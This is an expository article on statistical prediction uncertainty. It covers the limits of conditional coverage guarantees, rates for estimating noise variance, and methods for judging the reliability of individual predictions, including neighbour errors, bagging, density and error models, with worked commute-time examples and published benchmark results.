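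Colombo also derives a bound from the variance of coverage across inputs. For single-width intervals with a 95% target on a dataset of aerofoil noise, the estimated variance was 0.013. Taken at face value, this raises the guaranteed coverage for 90% of inputs from 50% to about 61%. But the estimate is shaky because it uses the share of covered cases among each input's $\log n$ nearest neighbours, or five when $n$ is a few hundred. Even if true coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, chance alone would give shares out of five a variance of about 0.0095.

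Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of the input. Marginal coverage keeps the mean of this function below $\alpha$. Lee and Ren keep its root mean square below $\alpha$, or the $k$-th root of its mean $k$-th power for a higher $k$. This gives more weight to inputs with high miss rates, much as the RMSE gives more weight to large errors than the MAE does.

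Estimating a squared miss rate takes two independent outcomes at the same input. If both fall outside the interval with probability 4%, the miss rate there is 20%. But when inputs are continuous, each has only one outcome. Lee and Ren therefore use miss rates averaged over a neighbourhood, which can contain two cases. With $\alpha$ at 10% and $k=2$, at most a quarter of neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 20% or more, because $(0.1/0.2)^2=0.25$ (leaving aside a normalising factor that their method estimates). Marginal coverage alone would allow up to half. If each neighbourhood in the running example is either all quiet or all noisy, the single half-width must rise from 1.93 to about 3.0 minutes, which raises coverage at the noisy inputs from 48% to 68%.

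### The centre is no easier to find

Under some assumptions, the centre of the outcomes at $x$ can be estimated more precisely than the next outcome can be predicted. In the skin cancer example, the confidence interval for the mean was a seventh as wide as the prediction interval, but it assumed a straight line and normal noise. Without assumptions, a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can move the mean by any amount without showing up in the data. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (Medarametla and Candès, 2021) therefore studies the conditional median, the value that half of the outcomes at $x$ fall below.

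If inputs are continuous and a method's interval contains the conditional median with probability $1-\alpha$, averaged over inputs, under every distribution, then the interval must also contain the next outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Such an interval can't shrink to a point, however much data there is, unless there is no noise.

The proof replaces the population with a long list of cases drawn from it, say a billion. Each input appears on the list once, with one outcome, so that outcome is also the list's median at that input. A method that covers medians on the list must therefore cover outcomes. 1,000 random draws from the list look like 1,000 draws from the population unless a case is drawn twice, which has probability at most 0.1%.

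Without further assumptions, an analyst also cannot divide the pointwise error into noise and model error. In the population, outcomes scatter around some curve. On the list, there is no noise, and the curve itself jumps wildly from one input to the next. The same data could come from either the population or the list.

By the converse theorem, any interval with coverage of $1-\alpha/2$ for the next outcome contains the conditional median with probability at least $1-\alpha$, because an interval that misses the median contains at most half of the outcomes at that input. A 95% split conformal interval is therefore also a 90% interval for the conditional median, though a wide one. This guarantee is again an average over inputs. In one of Medarametla and Candès's simulations, intervals of constant width contained the median 99% of the time overall but almost never contained it at some inputs.

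Repeated inputs help here too. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that confidence intervals for the conditional mean of a bounded outcome can shrink to zero width if the inputs take finitely many values, even when those values outnumber the training cases.

### What smoothness buys

In practice, analysts choose between a smooth curve with noise and a jagged curve without it by assuming the curve is smooth. *Effect of Mean on Variance Function Estimation in Nonparametric Regression* (Wang, Brown and colleagues, 2008) shows how much this assumption helps in estimating the noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$ at each input.

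Smoothness here means the number of derivatives a function has, which can be a fraction. For $a$ up to 1, a function has $a$ derivatives if its values at any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most a constant times $|x-x'|^a$. With $a=1$, the function can't be steeper than some fixed slope. With $a=1/4$ and a constant of 1, it can change by 0.1 over a distance of only 0.0001. For $a$ above 1, the function can be differentiated $k$ times, where $k$ is the largest whole number below $a$, and its $k$-th derivative satisfies the same kind of limit with exponent $a-k$.

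Let the mean $\mu$ have $a$ derivatives and the variance $\sigma^2$ have $b$ (the paper writes $\alpha$ and $\beta$), and take $n$ evenly spaced values of a single input. The best possible method then has a worst-case mean squared error in its estimate of $\sigma^2(x)$ that falls in proportion to

$$\max\left\{n^{-4a},\ n^{-2b/(2b+1)}\right\}.$$

Statisticians call this the minimax rate. Hall and Carroll published a slower rate in 1989, with $n^{-4a/(2a+1)}$ in place of $n^{-4a}$. Wang and colleagues trace the mistake to an integral that must be nonzero for the proof to work but is always zero.

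Their own method starts from the difference between each outcome and the next. If two drives with neighbouring departure times take 31 and 28 minutes, half the squared difference is 4.5, which is a crude estimate of the noise variance at that time of day. Averaging many such estimates over nearby inputs gives a better one. The term $n^{-2b/(2b+1)}$ is the usual error from averaging, since a wide neighbourhood blurs changes in the noise level and a narrow one contains too few cases. The term $n^{-4a}$ arises because the mean is unknown and part of the difference between neighbouring outcomes is a change in the mean. Neighbours are $1/n$ apart, so that change can be as large as $n^{-a}$. Its square can add about $n^{-2a}$ to the estimated variance, and so about $n^{-4a}$ to the squared error. Averaging doesn't remove this part, because the squared changes are never negative and so can't cancel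 each other.

Not knowing the mean therefore makes the error in the estimated variance fall more slowly only when the mean is very rough, with $a$ below $b/(4b+2)$. This threshold never exceeds a quarter of a derivative. Above it, the error falls at the same rate as if the analyst knew the mean exactly. For a variance with two derivatives, the threshold is a fifth of a derivative, and above it a hundred times as much data makes the typical error about 6.3 times smaller. If the mean has only a tenth of a derivative, the same increase makes the error 2.5 times smaller.

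Analysts more often estimate noise from squared residuals, after fitting the mean as accurately as they can. Wang and colleagues advise against this when the mean is rough. An accurate fit accepts some bias in exchange for less variance, but the bias goes into the residuals, and later averaging doesn't remove it. In their simulations, the true mean was either flat or a sine wave. For the flat mean, a residual-based method had a median squared error of 0.0030, slightly better than the difference method's 0.0038. For a wave with five cycles, the residual-based method's error rose to 0.072, while the difference method's was 0.0034. Counting the whole wave as noise would inflate the variance estimate by the wave's average squared height, 0.28, giving a squared error of about 0.079. The residual-based method had therefore probably smoothed the wave away and counted nearly all of it as noise. This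 failure can't be predicted from the minimax rate, because a sine wave has infinitely many derivatives and the rate describes what happens as $n$ grows. In a finite sample, a mean that is smooth in theory can still vary too quickly for the fit to follow.

An analyst can come within a logarithmic factor of the minimax rate without knowing $a$ or $b$, by using the estimator that Cai and Wang (2008) constructed in *Adaptive Variance Function Estimation in Heteroscedastic Nonparametric Regression*. But the rate still depends on how smooth the two functions are.

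The noise level is harder to estimate with more features. *Optimal estimation of variance in nonparametric regression with random design* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2019) shows that with $d$ features whose values are random, the mean needs $d/4$ derivatives before an analyst can estimate even a single, constant noise level at the ideal rate of $1/n$. For 20 features, that is five derivatives. If the mean has only two in every direction, the squared error of the noise estimate falls roughly as $n^{-0.57}$, and making it ten times smaller takes about 56 times as much data. If the effects of the features add up, a quarter of a derivative in each is enough, as it is with one feature.

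Smoothness also helps with intervals. According to *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, under mild regularity conditions, intervals with the right coverage within each small region approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. Practical methods for approximate conditional coverage rely on this kind of assumption.

### Whether a practitioner should worry

In practice, miss rates are unlikely to spike over a tiny range of inputs. Lee and Ren argue that where miss rates change smoothly, controlling them over neighbourhoods may be close enough to controlling them at each input, and that protecting against every conceivable function is needlessly conservative. An analyst who uses a regression model has also already assumed that similar inputs tend to have similar outcomes, because otherwise the predictions would be worthless.

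Vovk (2024), in *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness*, criticizes the demand for conditional validity itself. In one example, every outcome in a large training set exactly equals its input, and no two inputs are the same. Anyone would predict that the next outcome will equal the next input, and conformal prediction does so with an interval of zero width. But if the analyst treats the observed inputs as fixed, as the statistician Ronald Fisher recommended for regression, and assumes nothing about how outcomes at different inputs are related, the training data provide no information about the next outcome, which could have any distribution. Vovk concludes that analysts should relax the demand and treat approximate conditional validity as one aim among several.

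These arguments are convincing when the relationship is smooth and data are plentiful, but much less so otherwise. Some outcomes change abruptly. A patient who takes two interacting drugs may respond quite differently from patients who take only one of them, and a tax threshold can change people's behaviour from one pound of income to the next. The region without data can also be large. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, so any clinic's records lack nearly all of them. A new patient may well have one of the missing combinations, and the most similar past patients may differ in several respects, any of which could matter.

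The theorem also helps buyers judge claims about prediction intervals. If a supplier advertises finite intervals that are right 90% of the time for each individual customer, the buyer should ask what the supplier has assumed about the distribution. The guarantee requires some such assumption unless customers with exactly the same features recur often. Good results on test data don't establish the claim, because a test set can miss the same regions as the training set.

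The impossibility is a good reason to distrust guarantees about the error at a single input, but that error is still worth estimating. How much an estimate depends on untested assumptions varies from input to input. For the 8:30 drive, the driver has hundreds of recorded drives between 8:15 and 8:45, and has to assume only that nothing peculiar happens at 8:30 itself. For the midnight drive, there are only two recorded drives anywhere near it, so the estimate depends almost entirely on untested assumptions.

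## Judging a prediction by similar data and by disagreement among models

To judge the 8:30 prediction, a driver can look at how wrong the model was on other drives at about that time. Only two drives were near midnight, which is a reason to distrust a prediction for that time. Nicora, Abu-Hanna and Bellazzi (2022) state these two checks as principles in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*. Under the local fit principle, a prediction is reliable if the model performs well on the training cases most similar to the new one. Under the density principle, it is reliable if the new input resembles the training data. Another check is to refit the model on slightly different data and see how much the prediction changes.

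### Errors and outcomes nearby

Let $N(x)$ be the $k$ training cases whose inputs are nearest to $x$. The most direct estimate of the pointwise error is the model's root mean squared error on those cases:

$$s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N(x)}\big(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2}.$$

Briesemeister, Rahnenführer and Kohlbacher (2012), in *No Longer Confidential*, call this method CONFINE. They leave out the square root and choose $k$ by cross-validation. They also subtract the result from one, so that a higher score means a more reliable prediction.

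They allow the neighbours' errors to come either from the fitted model or from cross-validation, which predicts each case with a model fitted without it. Cross-validation is safer, because errors on the data used for fitting are smaller than errors on new data. In linear regression this gap is proportionally largest where cases are scarce, because an isolated case pulls the line towards itself.

Two other estimates use the neighbours' outcomes instead of the model's errors on them. With $\bar y$ for the neighbours' average outcome, these are

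$$\big|\bar y-\hat f(x)\big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i\in N(x)}(y_i-\bar y)^2.$$

The first measure is the gap between the neighbours' average outcome and the prediction. The second is the variance of the neighbours' outcomes, which Briesemeister and colleagues call CONFIVE.

Suppose the five recorded drives closest to 8:30 took 38, 44, 47, 52 and 64 minutes, and the model predicts 48 minutes for all of them and for the new drive. The root mean squared error on these neighbours is 8.8 minutes, and their outcomes have a standard deviation of 9.8 minutes. But their average is 49 minutes, only 1 minute from the prediction. This gap is a rough estimate of the model error but a poor measure of the noise, which causes most of the error at 8:30.

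The variance of the neighbours' outcomes has the opposite weakness. If outcomes rise steeply and without noise, this variance is large even when the model predicts every outcome perfectly.

Local cross-validation takes more computation. It fits small models to the neighbours alone, leaving out each neighbour in turn, and averages the resulting errors, weighting nearer neighbours more heavily. Because these errors come from the small models, they measure how hard the region is to predict rather than how well the original model predicts it.

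Density estimates use only the training inputs, not the outcomes. An analyst can count the training cases within a fixed distance of $x$, average the distances from $x$ to the training inputs, or estimate the probability density of inputs at $x$ and use its inverse as the expected relative size of the error.

### Refitting the model

*Bagging* draws, say, 50 new training sets from the original one, each the same size as the original and drawn with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. It fits a model $\hat f_b$ to each. The variance of their predictions at $x$,

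$$\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\hat f_b(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2,$$

where $B$ is the number of models and $\bar f(x)$ their average prediction, estimates how much the prediction depends on which cases happened to be in the training data. An *ensemble* of neural networks trained from different random starting weights gives a similar measure. Neither includes bias. Fifty straight lines fitted to curved data can agree closely on a wrong answer.

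In sensitivity analysis, the analyst adds the new input to the training data with an invented outcome above or below the model's prediction, refits the model, and predicts again at the same input. The analyst then repeats this with other invented outcomes. If the predictions vary widely, the original data did little to determine the prediction. If they move more in one direction than the other, this may indicate whether the original prediction is too high or too low.

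Sensitivity analysis can miss noise in the outcomes, as it does in linear regression. If the new input has leverage $h$ and the invented outcome is $\delta$ above the prediction, refitting raises the prediction by $\delta h/(1+h)$. That is 9% of $\delta$ when the leverage is 0.1 and a third of $\delta$ when it is 0.5. Leverage depends only on the inputs, so for a given $\delta$ the change is the same however noisy the outcomes are. An invented outcome $\delta$ below the prediction lowers it by the same amount, so the method also can't show whether the prediction is too high or too low here.

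### How well the estimates track errors

Bosnić and Kononenko (2010), in *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions*, compared nine estimates of these kinds on 28 data sets with 8 types of model, from linear regression to neural networks. For each of the 224 combinations of data set and model, they left out one case at a time, predicted it, and computed every estimate for it. They counted an estimate as successful if its correlation with the actual errors was positive and statistically significant.

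The best single estimate, which combined bagging variance with the gap between neighbours and prediction, succeeded in 54% of combinations. Density did not do notably well with any type of model. For regression trees, which predict one value for a whole region of inputs, the signed gap succeeded on 86% of data sets. Bosnić and Kononenko compared it with the signed error, so success means that the gap showed whether the prediction was too high or too low. Such an error is at least partly model error, and Bosnić and Kononenko suggest using the gap to correct the prediction.

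Results varied even more between data sets. On the cpu data set, 81% of the 72 pairings of an estimate with a model succeeded. Only two succeeded on fruitfly and one on brainsize, while chance alone would produce about two per data set. Brainsize has just 20 cases, but only four pairings succeeded on breasttumor, which has 286. The fault may not lie in the estimates, because if the pointwise error is nearly the same at every input, there is little variation to detect.

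No estimate was best for every data set and model, so Bosnić and Kononenko also used internal cross-validation to choose one for each combination. They divided the cases into parts, measured each estimate's correlation with the errors in every part, and kept the estimate with the highest average correlation. The chosen estimates succeeded in 73% of combinations. They tested this method on only 15 of the data sets because it takes so much computing. With 100 cases, it requires fitting at least 6,600 models.

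Those 15 data sets were no easier than the others, since the average success rate of all nine estimates was 37% on them and 40% on all 28. However, the paper appears to use the same cases to choose an estimate and to test it, which would make the chosen one look better than it is. A faster procedure, which chose the estimate from general features of the data and model, succeeded in 57% of combinations on all 28 data sets.

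A statistically significant correlation can also be very weak. With 294 cases, the most in any of the data sets, a correlation of 0.12 is significant. When Bosnić and Kononenko predicted the time to recurrence for 1,035 breast cancer patients, both procedures chose the combined estimate, which had a significant correlation of 0.071 with the error. That accounts for just half a percent of the variance in the realised errors, although even a perfect estimate would correlate only partly with them, because they are random draws. The density estimate had a correlation of −0.074, so errors were slightly smaller where data were scarcer.

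Briesemeister and colleagues turned each estimate into an interval width and measured the correlation between widths and absolute errors. They divided it by the highest correlation that the same widths and errors could have had in any order, so that 1 is the best possible score. Their peptide data consist of 12 sets of 1,157 to 3,089 protein fragments, with the strength of their binding to immune molecules as the outcome. Their compound data consist of eight sets of 66 to 397 chemicals, with biological activity as the outcome. They used linear regression and a non-linear method, support vector regression:

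| Estimate | Peptides, linear | Compounds, linear | Peptides, non-linear | Compounds, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' errors (CONFINE) | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Variance of neighbours' outcomes (CONFIVE) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Gap between neighbours and prediction | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Bagging variance | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Average distance to training data | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

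CONFINE did well on the larger data sets, while bagging was best for linear models on the small ones. Distance was nearly useless for the compounds. Even a score of 0.27 can help in choosing which predictions to act on. With linear regression on the peptides, the fifth of predictions with the narrowest CONFINE intervals had a mean squared error 39% below average. With the non-linear models, bagging did better on this measure, with an error 50% below average compared with 41% for CONFINE.

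In simulations with more than 100 cases, CONFINE scored 0.22 and CONFIVE only 0.05. The simulated outcome changed steeply with some of the inputs, so CONFIVE probably treated much of that change as a sign of error.

Neighbours' errors also helped identify unreliable weather forecasts in *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024). The study flagged a forecast if the average absolute error at its three nearest training points was high. Flagged forecasts had an RMSE 60% to 150% greater than average.

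### Combining density with local fit

*Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability* (Correia, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on hospital records of 4,412 patients, using a classifier that predicted whether each patient would be treated in or out of hospital. The best method scored each prediction by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1. The first was the number of training cases within a fixed distance of the new patient, divided by nine and capped at 1. The second was the share of those neighbours whose true category matched the new patient's predicted category, and the third was the share whose predicted category matched it. If a patient had six neighbours, five with a matching true category and all six with a matching predicted category, the score would be 6/9 × 5/6 × 1 = 0.56.

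The model was right for 73% of all patients and for nearly all of those with scores above 0.8. A score based only on the number of nearby cases in the predicted category did much worse. For one of the two categories, predictions with the highest scores were wrong about as often as those with the lowest. Correia and colleagues point out that this score can be high in a crowded region where the two categories overlap. Such overlap is the equivalent, in classification, of noise in regression.

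The combination did less well in regression. Correia (2025), in *Estimating Pointwise Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Context*, applied it to forecasts of daily hospital admissions for respiratory illness in Belo Horizonte, counting a forecast as wrong if it was off by more than 8 admissions. High scores no longer reliably meant low error rates. CONFINE also did badly, and the forecasts it scored as most reliable had a higher error rate than those it scored as least reliable. This may be partly because Correia used only seven neighbours and took their errors from the data used to fit the model. The best results came from multiplying a score for the variance of neighbours' outcomes by a score for density. Density may be more useful for this purpose than as an estimate of error by itself, because it shows whether the neighbours are close enough to be informative.

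Two of Correia's forecasts show why single cases are poor evidence about such scores. One July day had a high reliability score and a large error. Its seven nearest neighbours had between 47 and 64 admissions, but it had 92. The neighbours' outcomes didn't suggest such a jump, which may have had a cause that the features didn't include. Another day had a low score and almost no error. It had 31 admissions, while its neighbours had between 17 and 43. The low score was reasonable given that spread, and the forecast was probably accurate by luck.

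### Noise is not scarcity

Density and disagreement among models measure how well the data determine the prediction, so they can rank predictions in the wrong order when the noise varies between inputs. Suppose a commute model averages the recorded drives at each hour. It has 400 drives at 8:30, where the noise has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and two at midnight, where the standard deviation is 2 minutes. Across different samples of drives, the average would vary by $10/\sqrt{400}=0.5$ minutes at 8:30 and $2/\sqrt{2}=1.4$ minutes at midnight. Both density and disagreement suggest that the midnight prediction is less reliable. But including the noise gives a typical error of 10 minutes at 8:30 and 2.4 minutes at midnight.

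With more drives at 8:30, the disagreement among models there would shrink towards zero, but the typical error would stay at 10 minutes. Disagreement ranks inputs correctly if they have similar amounts of data, because it then increases with the noise. This may be one reason bagging often succeeds in experiments.

Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, separate the effects of scarcity and noise. They start from linear regression, where the prediction at $x$ is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Let $a_i(x)$ be the weight of case $i$, that is, how much the prediction rises when that case's outcome rises by one unit. If the noise is the same everywhere, the estimated variance of the prediction is

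$$V_{\text{Ho}}(x)=\hat\sigma^2\sum_i a_i(x)^2,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the mean squared residual over all training cases.

This variance depends on $x$ through the weights, even though the noise does not. For a straight line, it is essentially the variance used to compute the confidence intervals in the skin cancer example. Those intervals were wider at the edge of the data, although the formula assumed equal noise at every latitude.

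Nodet and George's second estimator allows the noise to vary. It adds up the squared changes in the prediction when each training case is left out in turn, which for linear regression gives

$$V_{\text{HeC3}}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)^2\left(\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}\right)^2.$$

Here $e_i$ is the residual of case $i$ and $h_i$ is its leverage. Dividing by $1-h_i$ corrects for the case's influence on its own prediction. Each weight now multiplies that case's error instead of the global error level.

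A model trained on 1,000 cases from the earlier example predicts the average of each group. The 900 quiet cases have a noise standard deviation of 1 minute, and the 100 noisy cases have one of 3 minutes. The true standard errors of the averages are 0.033 minutes for the quiet group and 0.30 for the noisy group. The first estimator uses the pooled variance of 1.8 for both groups, which gives 0.045 for the quiet group and 0.13 for the noisy group, less than half the true value. The second estimator should come close to both true values. Neither estimator includes the noise in a single outcome, which in the noisy group has a standard deviation of 3 minutes, ten times the true standard error of the average.

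The ratio of the two estimators does reveal differences in noise. Dividing the second by the first largely cancels the effect of scarcity and leaves

$$\frac{V_{\text{HeC3}}(x)}{V_{\text{Ho}}(x)}=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_i a_i(x)^2\,\big(e_i/(1-h_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i a_i(x)^2}.$$

This is a weighted average of squared errors, relative to their global level. It works much like CONFINE, but takes the neighbours to be the cases that most influence the prediction. In the example, it is about 5 for the noisy group and 0.56 for the quiet one, however many cases each group has.

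Cases that influence a prediction can have inputs far from the one being predicted. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (2019), which approximates the effect of retraining on resampled data, gives an example with one input variable where cases that shift the model's parameters in similar directions are not always near each other.

Nodet and George apply their formulas to neural networks by treating the network as linear for small changes in its fitted weights, with the derivatives of its output with respect to each weight as the features. They trained small networks on an artificial curve with extra noise near its centre and compared the estimators with the actual variance over 100 repeated data sets. The constant-noise estimator was too low where the noise was high and too high elsewhere, while the other estimator closely matched the actual variance.

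They then trained image classifiers after giving random labels to one kind of image and removing another kind from the training data. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, they compared randomly chosen images of the mislabelled kind with randomly chosen other images. The ratio of the two estimators was higher for the mislabelled image 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the constant-noise estimator alone. The ratio was worse than the constant-noise estimator at finding images of the removed kind, at 69% compared with 80%.

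The linear approximation takes minutes, whereas training ten networks takes hours, but it may be inaccurate for large changes in the weights. In *Pointwise Confidence Estimation in the Non-linear ℓ²-regularized Least Squares*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026) prove a confidence bound for a non-linear model's prediction at any fixed input. This bound also treats the training inputs as fixed.

### The cost of a small neighbourhood

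The model's errors on neighbouring data points include the noise, whereas the main weakness of density and disagreement among models is that they miss it. Neighbours' errors also include the model error, so they are suitable for estimating the pointwise error, but they don't show whether more data would reduce that error. The main difficulty is choosing how many neighbours to use.

With few neighbours, the estimate is itself noisy. If the errors are normal with mean zero, the root mean square of $k$ of them has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2k}$, which is 16% for 20 neighbours and 27% for the seven that Correia used. The relative standard error is larger when the errors have fatter tails. With Laplace errors, it is about 25% for 20 neighbours.

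Suppose the true standard deviation of the error is 10 minutes, but an analyst estimates it as 8 from 20 neighbours. The half-width of a 90% interval should be 16.4 minutes, but the analyst reports 13.2, and that interval covers only about 81% of outcomes. An estimate at least this far below the truth would occur at about one input in nine. Overestimates don't make up for this, because an estimate that is 20% too high raises coverage by only five points, to 95%. Halving the relative standard error from 16% to 8% requires 80 neighbours.

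But a larger neighbourhood averages over changes in the noise. Suppose the noise standard deviation is 3 minutes in a noisy region and 1 minute in a quiet one, as before, and half the neighbours of a noisy input near the boundary are quiet. The estimated scale is then $\sqrt{(9+1)/2}$, or 2.2 minutes. Adding neighbours in the same proportion would make this estimate steadier but would not correct it. A 90% interval based on 2.2 minutes covers about 78% of outcomes at the noisy input and more than 99.9% at a quiet input just across the boundary.

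The neighbours are farther away when there are more features. With 1,000 drives spread evenly over three hours, the 20 nearest to a given departure time span less than four minutes. With ten features and cases spread evenly over all of them, a cube that holds 20 of 1,000 cases must cover 68% of the range of every feature, so the average error of those 20 cases is not very local. In the simulations by Briesemeister and colleagues, CONFINE's score fell from 0.19 when the model used at most ten features to 0.05 when it used more.

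Some features may be unrelated to the size of the error, but an ordinary distance gives them as much weight as the features that are related to it. An analyst who knows which features matter can measure distance using only those, whereas an error model has to learn them from past errors.

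## Training a second model to predict the error

An error model is a regression model that predicts the size of another model's error. If the first model predicts driving times, the error model can learn from past errors that their size depends on the hour of departure but not on the colour of the car. Adomavicius and Wang (2022), in *Improving Reliability Estimation for Individual Numeric Predictions*, propose the estimated absolute error as the measure of how reliable a single prediction is. A prediction reported as "48 minutes, probably off by about 8" is easy to understand. Estimating the error is an ordinary regression problem, so an analyst can use any regression method, with any first model, without assuming a distribution for the errors. On several real data sets, this approach improved on earlier reliability estimates, especially where the prediction problem was complex.

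The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the first model and collect its errors on cases that played no part in the fitting.
2. Turn each error into a target: its absolute value, its square, the logarithm of its size, or a yes-or-no record of whether it exceeded a threshold.
3. Fit the error model to predict this target from the inputs. Extra features can help, such as the density of the training data or the disagreement in an ensemble.
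4. For a new input, report the first model's prediction along with the error model's.

### Why training errors are too small

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) warn in *DEUP* that an error model trained on the first model's training errors will generally give estimates that are too low, because those errors are smaller than errors on new data. In one test on simulated fluid flow, Scheinker (2026) found in *Round-Trip Consistency* that errors on the training simulations understated errors in actual use by a factor of 4.8 on average.

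The understatement varies across inputs. The commute model averages the recorded drives at each hour, with 400 drives at 8:30 and two at midnight. Each midnight drive makes up half of the average it is compared with. With a noise standard deviation of 2 minutes, the typical training error at midnight is 1.4 minutes, while the typical error on a new midnight drive is 2.4. At 8:30, one drive hardly moves the average, and both typical errors are 10 minutes. An error model trained on these errors would be right at 8:30 and 42% too low at midnight. In linear regression with constant noise, the ratio of the typical training error to the typical new error is $\sqrt{(1-h)/(1+h)}$, where $h$ is the leverage of the input. A model that passes through every training point has zero error at each of them, so an error model trained on those errors would predict zero error everywhere.

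Setting data aside avoids this but leaves fewer cases for training the first model. *Cross-fitting* measures the error on every case using a model that wasn't trained on that case. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, fits the first model on four, records its errors on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. The analyst then trains the error model on all the recorded errors and refits the first model on all the data. Lahlou and colleagues use a version of this when data are too scarce for a separate validation set.

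Cross-fitting overestimates the final model's error because the recorded errors come from models trained on less data. If the analyst leaves out one drive at a time, each midnight prediction depends on a single other drive, and the typical error is 2.8 minutes. That is 15% too high, a smaller bias than that of the training errors, which are 42% too low.

### What the target determines

A method that minimises squared error estimates the mean of its target, and a method that minimises absolute error estimates the median. Two error models can therefore learn from the same errors, return different numbers and both be right. Suppose the errors at 8:30 have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. With unlimited data, the error model would return:

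| Target | Fitting minimises | Quantity estimated | Normal errors | Laplace errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Squared error | Mean square (root shown) | 10.0 min | 10.0 min |
| Absolute error | Squared error | Mean | 8.0 min | 7.1 min |
| Absolute error | Absolute error | Median | 6.7 min | 4.9 min |
| Log of absolute error | Squared error | Geometric mean (log undone) | 5.3 min | 4.0 min |
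| Error above 15 min? | Squared error | Exceedance probability | 13% | 12% |

Converting one figure into another requires an assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The root mean square is 1.25 times the mean absolute error if errors are normal and 1.41 times if they follow the Laplace distribution. An analyst who trains on logarithms and reports the result as the average error would understate it by about a third if errors are normal and by 44% if they are Laplace.

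The second model can also predict a high quantile of the errors. In *Can a single neuron learn predictive uncertainty?*, Solano-Carrillo (2021) trains a single neuron on held-out errors until its one weight equals the desired quantile. The estimate is the same for every input, and Solano-Carrillo cautions that it may be invalid when the errors are heteroscedastic.

All of these targets are very noisy, because each comes from a single realised error. In the earlier example, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 minute at 90% of inputs and 3 minutes at the other 10%. Even an error model that used the correct standard deviation at every input would explain only 26% of the variance in the absolute errors. A low share of explained variance therefore does not prove that an error model has failed, and fitting the training errors more closely to raise that share may only fit noise.

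The choice of target also determines which cases have the most influence. In the same example, the noisy tenth of inputs accounts for 90% of the random scatter in the squared errors, 50% of the scatter in the absolute errors and 10% of the scatter in their logarithms. With squared targets, a few large errors can shape the whole fit, including the estimates for quiet inputs if the error model is too simple to treat them separately. Logarithms cause a different problem, because a prediction that happens to be right to within a second produces a large negative target, and an error of exactly zero has no logarithm.

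### Attaching a variance to a fixed predictor

An error model can also return the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of a normal distribution centred on the first model's prediction. Camporeale and Carè (2021) developed *ACCRUE* to do this for physics and engineering simulations that produce one number per run and take too long to run many times. It estimates $\sigma(x)$ using only the inputs and past errors, without changing the simulation.

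The usual way to fit $\sigma$ is to minimise a penalty based on the likelihood, which for an error $\varepsilon$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log\sigma+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a single case, the likelihood penalty is lowest at $\sigma=|\varepsilon|$. Another common penalty, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is lowest at about $1.2\,|\varepsilon|$. Under either penalty, a flexible enough error model gets its best result by matching $\sigma$ closely to the size of each error, so a prediction that was right by luck gets a $\sigma$ close to zero. Camporeale and Carè demonstrated this on artificial data by moving the variances step by step from their true values towards the squared errors. The likelihood penalty fell from 0.45 to 0.07, while the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies less and less well.

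Their remedy adds a second penalty for the gap between the distribution of the standardised errors and a standard normal. If $\sigma(x)$ copies the sizes of the errors, all standardised errors have the same size, so their distribution is far from normal and the second penalty rises as the first falls. The second penalty can't be used alone, because many different sets of variances minimise it. They also make $\sigma(x)$ a small neural network or a polynomial, which prevents it from jumping between similar inputs.

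Camporeale and Carè tested the method on eight real data sets, with 50 runs each, and measured the largest gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The combined penalty had a smaller median gap than the CRPS alone on all eight, with 2.6% against 12.5% for power plant output and 11.5% against 22.6% for concrete strength. Its gap was still 19.5% on a yacht data set with 308 cases. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 9% there, since at most 92 cases were available for testing. Camporeale and Carè also appear to have measured the first model's errors on its own training data, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

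The method assigns larger variances where the first model's mean is wrong. This is an advantage when estimating the pointwise error, which includes the model error. But the variance then no longer estimates the noise, and a normal distribution centred on the wrong mean puts too much probability on one side.

### Warnings of large errors

Some users only need a warning that a prediction could be off by more than they can tolerate. Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, show that the best detector gives a warning at an input $x$ whenever

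$$\mathbb{P}\big(|Y-\hat f(x)|>\varepsilon \mid X=x\big)>\gamma.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest tolerable error, and $\gamma$ controls the detector's sensitivity. No other rule catches more large errors at the same rate of false alarms. Altieri and colleagues remark that the problem becomes trivial if the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is the same at every input, because the rule then flags either all predictions or none. This happens when a model predicts the true mean and the noise is constant.

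Even the best detector can be far from reliable. If errors above 2 minutes count as large in the quiet and noisy example, the probability of a large error is 4.6% at quiet inputs and 50% at noisy ones, so any $\gamma$ between these values flags exactly the noisy inputs. Half of the warnings are false, and the detector misses the 45% of large errors that occur at quiet inputs. A common measure of such detectors is the chance that a randomly chosen large error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen small one. This chance is 50% for guessing and only 75% for this ideal detector.

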